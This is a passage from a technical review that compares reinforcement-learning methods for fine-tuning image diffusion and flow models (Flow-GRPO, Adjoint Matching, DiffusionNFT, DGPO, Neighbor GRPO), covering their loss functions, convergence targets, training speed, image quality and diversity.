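A prompt whose images all score about the same therefore gets a much stronger tilt than one with widely spread scores. The spread also changes during training, so the target distribution changes too.

Flow-GRPO's loss evaluates the KL penalty at the states in stored rollouts and treats those states as fixed. The penalty's gradient therefore leaves out how an early step changes the penalty at later steps.

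Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model chooses early, with equal probability, between a sunset and a noon beach. Every sunset scores 0.6. A noon beach scores 1 if its sky is garish and 0 otherwise, and the reference model makes only one noon sky in a thousand garish. Because garish skies are so rare, only 5% of images in the reward-tilted distribution are noon beaches. With Flow-GRPO's loss, the model learns to make 96% of noon skies garish in the late steps. This raises the expected reward of choosing noon to 0.96, and the model then chooses noon 97% of the time. The loss penalizes each step separately, so the early choice of noon doesn't account for the penalty that the late steps incur by making the sky garish.

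Clipping has a smaller effect on the ideal endpoint. Once training has converged, the old and current models are the same, so every importance ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. Before then, lopsided clipping can change the path training takes and where a finite run stops.

*Reward Score Matching* helps separate choices that affect the endpoint from those that affect only speed. It rewrites many training methods as regression toward

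s_ref + γ_t·Ψ_t

where s_ref is the reference model's score and Ψ_t estimates the direction that leads to higher-reward images, divided by β. The method also multiplies the squared error by a weight at each time. In principle, changing that weight affects how fast the network learns at that time, while changing γ_t moves the score it is learning.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO have γ_t = 1. In TempFlow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard, γ_t depends on the noise, so their reweighting can change where training converges when the KL penalty is on. The formula also includes a term that pulls toward the model that generated the rollouts, but this term is inactive during the first update on each batch.

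The paper proves that these losses share a form, but the methods can still end at different distributions because they estimate Ψ_t differently. Methods that use the reward's gradient have low random error but a large bias at noisy steps. GRPO needs only the reward itself, and its estimates become noisier toward the end of denoising. A redesign based on this analysis reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute. This result measures efficiency and gives little evidence about whether the trained model's distribution matches p*.

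### Steering without training

Some methods leave the network unchanged and push each sample toward higher reward while generating it. They aim at the same tilted distribution, but *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that a common approximation overshoots it. Exact guidance needs the average of exp(r/β) over all the images that a noisy state could become, but samplers often estimate this average from one or a few images.

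For a single number with variance 1, a reward of −(x − a)² (where a is now the preferred value) and β = 1, the target distribution has a mean two thirds of the way from the original mean to a and a variance of 0.33. One-image guidance moves the mean slightly past a and cuts the variance to 0.14. Using more images brings the result closer to the target, but only slowly. The same approximation can also fail to shift probability between separate modes. If one mode has a higher reward but the reward is constant within each, the reward gradient is zero there and the guidance leaves the modes' shares unchanged.

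These results show that reward hacking can come from a poor approximation to tilting even when the reward is a simple quadratic. They concern sampling with an untrained network, so they don't establish where GRPO converges.

### What happens in real generators?

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the memoryless schedule on their own text-to-image flow model, with ImageReward as the reward. Their training method, Adjoint Matching, generates an image with the SDE and carries the reward's gradient back along the path through the original network. At each time, this gives a direction that would raise the reward, and the method trains the change in velocity to match it.

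With the memoryless schedule, ImageReward reached 0.88, compared with 0.01 for a constant noise level of 1, when each model generated images with the SDE it had trained with. DreamSim diversity was lower, at 34.5 against 41.3. Both differences are in the direction that the starting-noise bias predicts, though the schedules may also differ in how fast they learn. (The ODE results for this comparison are less reliable. Four of the constant-noise model's scores match those of a different run in the same paper to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.)

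The model that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues trained was probably still far from the reward-tilted distribution. They multiplied ImageReward by 12,500, which corresponds to β = 0.00008, so a difference of 0.01 in ImageReward should multiply the odds between two images by e¹²⁵. Yet with the ODE sampler the model kept about two thirds of its original diversity, 37.2 compared with 56.5. The proof concerns the optimum, and a finite training run can stop long before it. Some of the diversity in such results may therefore come from incomplete training.

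They also varied the number of sampling steps for models trained with 40. The table gives ImageReward scores.

| Sampling steps | Original, SDE | Original, ODE | Trained, SDE | Trained, ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.28 | −1.39 | −2.10 | 0.61 |
| 40 | −1.38 | −0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 100 | −0.88 | −0.88 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 200 | −0.85 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The original model's gap closes by 100 sampling steps, as the theory of equal marginals predicts. The trained model's gap stays at about 0.1, so coarse sampling can't be its only cause. This gap is not much larger than the standard errors of about 0.05, but it suggests that training left the velocity and score slightly inconsistent.

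Sheng and colleagues measured the gap while training Stable Diffusion v1.5 on PickScore with DDPO, using somewhat more noise than usual, until the reward collapsed at step 1,476. The numbers below are the SDE's score minus the ODE's.

| Training step | ImageReward gap | PickScore gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.115 |
| 600 | 0.028 | 0.118 |
| 1,200 | 0.006 | 0.129 |
| 1,400 | 0.020 | 0.090 |
| 1,476 | 0.564 | 0.907 |

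They conclude that the gap narrows as training improves the images. This is clear for ImageReward, but the gap in PickScore, the score they were optimizing, hardly narrowed until late in the run. Both gaps then widened sharply when the reward collapsed. It would help to also score images from the ODE sampler during training, because part of a failure may not show up in the SDE rewards.

Training FLUX with MixGRPO, which adds noise at only a few steps, brought the reward gap between the samplers close to zero. Moderately higher noise also improved the ODE images in some runs. After 200 steps of DDPO on ImageReward, noise at 1, 1.2 and 1.5 times the standard level gave ODE scores of 0.84, 0.92 and 0.77. However, samplers with equal average rewards can still produce different distributions, and these tests didn't compare the samplers' diversity.

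Missing the exact reward-tilted distribution may be acceptable if training becomes easier. In *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) train with the ODE sampler throughout and acknowledge that this doesn't produce exactly the tilted distribution. Their method penalizes changes to the velocity, avoids the very large early noise of the memoryless schedule, and can restrict training to the last few denoising steps.

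They trained FLUX.2-Klein-4B on HPSv2 and compared their method with DRaFT-1, which passes the reward's gradient back through the last sampling step. LPIPS measures visual distance between images of the same prompt, and coverage measures how much of the original model's range remains.

| Training | HPSv2 | LPIPS diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.290 | 0.505 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 0.401 | 0.080 |
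| ODE method, quadratic penalty | 0.413 | 0.448 | 0.376 |
| ODE method, fourth-power penalty | 0.449 | 0.420 | 0.204 |

The version with the quadratic penalty preserved the most variety, but its reward was well below DRaFT-1's. The fourth-power version is a fairer comparison because its reward nearly matches DRaFT-1's. It still had better coverage than DRaFT-1, but only slightly better LPIPS. Much of the apparent gain in diversity therefore came from optimizing the reward less.

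## Do methods that train on the forward process avoid these problems?

Methods that train on the forward process avoid the problems caused by the random sampler, such as leftover noise and lopsided clipping, but not those caused by the reward. In the closest comparison, a forward-process method trained much faster than Flow-GRPO, but with rule-based rewards its other quality scores were no better. The effect of these methods on diversity is mostly unknown, because the papers that introduced them show no more than sample images.

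### Learning from finished images

The forward process mixes a finished image with noise, as in pretraining. A generator can learn from rewards in the same way, using its own images:

1. Generate a group of images for a prompt with any sampler, usually the ODE sampler, and score them.
2. Blend each image x_0 with fresh noise x_1 at some time t to get x_t.
3. Compute the pretraining error ℓ = ‖v_θ(x_t, t) − y‖², where y = x_1 − x_0 is the target velocity.
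4. Change the weights to lower the error on high-scoring images and raise it on low-scoring ones.

Lowering the error on an image makes the generator more likely to produce it. Averaged over times and noise samples, with a suitable weight for each time, the error gives a bound on the image's log-probability, known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Training therefore needs no step probabilities and doesn't have to store the intermediate states of a rollout. (DDRL also trains on noised images, but it uses them to anchor the model to a dataset.)

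The fresh noise is unrelated to the noise the image was generated from, so the starting noise has no special role in training, as with a memoryless schedule.

### Advantage Weighted Matching

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, multiply each image's error by its advantage. Leaving out the weights for different times, the loss is

L = A·ℓ + β·‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

The update moves the predicted velocity toward y at six noise levels for an image with an advantage of 1.4, and away from y by the same rule for an image with an advantage of −1.4. The second term is a KL penalty. Its reference model is a moving average of recent versions of the generator, so the penalty mainly limits how fast the generator changes, as in GARDO.

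The paper also argues that DDPO, on which Flow-GRPO builds, already does something similar with worse data. A stored denoising step runs from x_t to x_s, and making it more probable pulls the model's prediction toward x_s, which is still noisy. Xue, Ge and colleagues prove that noisy and clean targets teach the same score on average, but that a noisy target adds this much variance to each number in the latent:

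κ = (1 − t)²s² / (t²·[t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²])

κ is 3.2 for a step from 0.5 to 0.4 and 18 for a shorter step from 0.5 to 0.475, although a sampler with shorter steps also supplies more targets to average over. In pretraining experiments with small generators on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, two standard image datasets, noisy targets gave worse images for the same amount of training. The proof assumes exact sampling at the memoryless noise level, a = √2, so it describes Flow-GRPO at a = 0.7 only approximately.

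The same theory implies a limit on what Advantage Weighted Matching can fix. At the first update on a batch, its average gradient at each time equals DDPO's up to a positive scale factor. The method mainly removes random error. If the average gradient pushes the model toward sunsets over noon beaches, a less noisy estimate will do the same.

### Why a negative weight can make the loss diverge

An ordinary squared-error loss can't fall below zero, but one with a negative weight has no minimum, because the network can always lower it by predicting a velocity further from the target.

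Suppose a noisy state could equally well have come from either of two images, with target velocities of 1 and −1 and advantages of 1 and −1. The average loss for a predicted velocity v is

½(v − 1)² − ½(v + 1)² = −2v

which keeps falling as v grows. In general, the loss has a minimum at a noisy state only if the images that could have produced that state have a positive average advantage. Near pure noise, every image in the group could have produced it, so the average is close to zero. Near a finished low-scoring image, it is negative.

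Advantage Weighted Matching limits the damage by making only one update on each batch before generating new images, and by using a KL penalty that pulls the velocity back toward the reference velocity, v_ref. With v_ref = 0 and the main experiments' setting of β = 1, the example's loss becomes v² − 2v, which has its minimum at v = 1. The penalty isn't a complete safeguard, since an image with an advantage of −1.5 would still leave a negative coefficient on v² at low noise. Tripling β kept training stable but slowed it.

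Another option is to use only positive weights, as *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) did earlier. This makes the loss well behaved, but repeated reweighting concentrates the generator on the highest-reward images. The paper analyzes this collapse and adds a penalty based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

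### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, keep both weights positive and still learn from bad images. They first convert each reward into a number between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½·clip((reward − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

Here Z sets the scale and can be the standard deviation of all rewards. An image with r = 0.8 counts as 80% good and 20% bad. The method then forms two velocities from the current model and the model that generated the images:

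v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ

L = r·‖v⁺ − y‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − y‖²

This β is not a KL weight. v⁺ and v⁻ lie on opposite sides of v_old. For a good image, the update moves v⁺ toward the target, and v_θ moves in the same direction, while for a bad image it moves v⁻ toward the target, and v_θ moves in the opposite direction.

In the two-image example, with v_old = 0 and r equal to 1 and 0, the average loss is (βv − 1)². At β = 1 the minimum is at v = 1, the good image's velocity. At β = 0.1 it is at v = 10, far beyond either image's velocity. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found training stable with β near 1, though they sometimes used 0.1 to raise the reward faster.

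Expanding the squares makes the relation to Advantage Weighted Matching clearer:

L = β²‖v_θ − v_old‖² − 2β(2r − 1)·(v_θ − v_old)·(y − v_old) + constant

The factor 2r − 1 is a clipped advantage, so the loss contains the same signed pull, plus a penalty for moving away from the old model. This penalty has the same strength for every image. The first update on a batch points in the same direction under both methods, apart from differences due to clipping and the weights given to different times.

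The reward collapsed almost immediately when DiffusionNFT was trained without the loss on v⁻. It also collapsed when the latest model was always used for sampling, so DiffusionNFT samples from a moving average that lags behind the latest model. The published algorithm has no penalty for moving away from the original generator, so small changes can add up, as they do with clipping.

Zheng and colleagues also argue that training on the forward process keeps the velocity consistent with the images the model produces, which Flow-GRPO doesn't guarantee. But their loss protects this consistency less than pretraining does. If every image has r = ½, the loss is minimized at v_θ = v_old, so it preserves any existing inconsistency instead of correcting it. The ideal update also extrapolates beyond the old velocity, much as classifier-free guidance does, and the result need not be the average velocity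 for any set of images.

*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts the method to networks that predict the average velocity over a time interval, which lets them generate images in fewer steps.

### Group preferences and nearby starts

Direct group preference optimization (DGPO), from *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025), divides a group into images with positive and negative advantages and trains the model to prefer the first set. With ℓ_ref for the reference model's error, its loss is

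L = −log sigmoid(−c·Σ A_i·(ℓ_i − ℓ_ref,i))

where c is a positive constant. The sum is again an advantage-weighted matching loss. The sigmoid weakens the push once the model separates good from bad images much better than the reference model does, so the loss can't fall below zero.

Training on the generator's own images can also teach the network their flaws. DGPO trains on images generated in ten steps, which tend to be blurry, and the network learned the blur when it trained at all noise levels. DGPO therefore skips the times closest to t = 0, where noise is lowest. Without this, the pictures became visibly much worse but text accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.95, so the problem would hardly have shown in the reward. In DiffusionNFT, giving more weight to low-noise times made training collapse.

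He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, also drop the SDE but don't train on the forward process. They create similar starting noises by mixing one shared sample x* with a separate sample δ_i for each image:

start_i = √(1 − σ²)·x* + σ·δ_i

The ODE sampler turns each starting point into an image. At a given time, the method picks one path as an anchor and assigns each path in the group an artificial probability, which is higher for paths closer to the anchor. Raising the probability of a high-scoring path pulls the anchor toward it. The method computes GRPO's importance ratios from these probabilities, so it still uses clipping.

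### How much faster is the training?

All the speedups below are relative to Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but they use different tasks and settings.

| Method | Reported speedup | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | 3 to 25 times | Wall-clock time on four single-reward tasks |
| Advantage Weighted Matching, early settings | 24 times | Text accuracy of 0.89 in 17.6 GPU-hours instead of 415.9 |
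| Advantage Weighted Matching, later settings | 35 times | PickScore of about 23.1 in 27.6 GPU-hours instead of 956.1 |
| DGPO | about 20 times | Overall training time, with nearly 30 times on GenEval |

These speedups are mostly best cases. The early version of Advantage Weighted Matching was 8 times faster on GenEval, and the speedup on FLUX was 7 to 9 times. Some runs also save time by turning off classifier-free guidance, which requires an extra prediction at each step.

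DiffusionNFT's gain on GenEval looks larger than it is because its starting score is measured without guidance. Its score rises from 0.24 to 0.98, while Flow-GRPO's usual run starts from the same generator but goes from 0.63 to 0.95. Part of DiffusionNFT's gain may replace what guidance would have provided. Its real advantage is speed. It reached 0.98 after 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO took 4,000 to reach 0.97 when Zheng and colleagues also started it from 0.24.

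Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, tried to find the source of that speed by varying the training objective, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately. Estimating an image's likelihood with the ELBO mattered most, and it helped with several objectives. The ODE sampler also helped, but less. Their best method reached 0.95 on GenEval in 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times faster than Flow-GRPO and twice as fast as DiffusionNFT. In their setup, DiffusionNFT was therefore only about 2.3 times faster than Flow-GRPO, so the larger speedups probably depend a lot on the task and on how each method is tuned.

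### Does image quality hold up?

The most direct comparison is among the runs that Zheng and colleagues started from the same unguided generator. The last column shows the gold score, calculated with GRPO-Guard's formula from the three scores before it, relative to the original generator with guidance.

| Reward | Training | Iterations | Reward reached | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold score |
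|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None, with guidance | – | – | 0.279 | 0.85 | 3.03 | 1.00 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 0.97 | 0.248 | 0.74 | 2.87 | 0.90 |
| GenEval | DiffusionNFT | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.251 | 0.68 | 2.91 | 0.89 |
| Text | Flow-GRPO | 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.257 | 0.31 | 2.86 | 0.74 |
| Text | DiffusionNFT | 150 | 0.97 | 0.246 | 0.37 | 2.81 | 0.75 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 4,000 | 23.62 | 0.295 | 1.17 | 3.17 | 1.16 |
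| PickScore | DiffusionNFT | 2,000 | 24.03 | 0.315 | 1.29 | 3.40 | 1.26 |

With the two rule-based rewards, the methods have almost the same gold score, and both are below the original generator with guidance. The GenEval shortfall may be partly because training never restored the quality that guidance normally adds. This can't explain the shortfall in the text runs, because Zheng and colleagues turned guidance back on for the other scores after finding that text training had harmed them.

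DiffusionNFT did better on PickScore. One likely reason is that PickScore is sensitive to leftover noise, which the ODE sampler avoids. In another test, when Zheng and colleagues varied only the sampler that generated DiffusionNFT's training images, the ODE sampler's advantage over the SDE sampler was especially clear on PickScore. But CPS also removes the leftover noise while keeping a random sampler, so avoiding it doesn't require forward-process training.

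DGPO's held-out scores are closer to those of Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. After GenEval training, its DeQA score was almost unchanged at 4.03 and its ImageReward rose to 1.08, both slightly above Flow-GRPO's. Like that version of Flow-GRPO, DGPO compares the model with a reference model throughout training. A fixed reference may therefore protect quality more than the choice between forward and reverse training. However, DGPO and DiffusionNFT also differ in other ways.

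Neighbor GRPO gives further evidence that the reward matters more than the sampler. The table shows its results on FLUX.1-dev, with a separate row for the reweighting it proposes for groups with similar rewards.

| Training | Rewards | HPS | CLIP score | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.310 | 0.389 | 3.211 |
| DanceGRPO | HPS | 0.356 | 0.366 | 3.114 |
| Neighbor GRPO | HPS | 0.379 | 0.368 | 3.132 |
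| Neighbor GRPO, reweighted | HPS | 0.372 | 0.371 | 3.166 |
| MixGRPO | HPS, PickScore, ImageReward | 0.366 | 0.382 | 3.257 |
| Neighbor GRPO, 8 sampling steps | HPS, PickScore, ImageReward | 0.366 | 0.391 | 3.334 |

Training on HPS alone lowered the CLIP score and UnifiedReward below the original generator's, even though no SDE was involved. Training on three rewards raised both above the original's. DiffusionNFT also improved every held-out score when Zheng and colleagues trained it on five rewards in several stages. Its ImageReward reached 1.49 and its UnifiedReward 3.49. They compared this model with Flow-GRPO models trained on one reward each, so the result is stronger evidence about combining rewards than about the forward process.

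### What happens to diversity?

Forward-process training still pushes the generator to concentrate on whatever scores best. In the two-beach example, sunsets have an average reward of 0.80 and noon beaches 0.79. If Z is 0.05, sunsets start with r = 0.55 in DiffusionNFT and noon beaches with r = 0.45. At β = 1, the ideal update roughly multiplies each image's probability by its r and rescales the total to 1. If every round matched this ideal exactly, sunsets would grow from 50% to 95% of the images in 14 rounds. Real updates are smaller and less exact, but they push in the same direction.

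There is little published evidence on whether this happens. Zheng and colleagues report eight scores, but each rates one image at a time, so none measures variety between seeds. The main DGPO results don't measure it either, as they cover only task performance, image quality and preference.

Xue, Ge and colleagues show images from FLUX after 600 updates, with four seeds for each of four prompts, including "A regal lion". The four seeds give clearly different pictures, so training had not collapsed completely. But without a diversity score or matching images from the original FLUX, readers could easily miss a loss of, say, a third of the variety.

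He, Feng and colleagues show groups of images from Neighbor GRPO after 300 iterations, but the images in each group come from deliberately similar starting noises. At their setting of σ = 0.3, any two starting noises have a correlation of 0.91, so we can't tell from these images how much those from independent seeds would differ. The paper also reports "generic average faces" as a symptom of reward hacking when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, which suggests that at least one familiar form of sameness can appear without an SDE.
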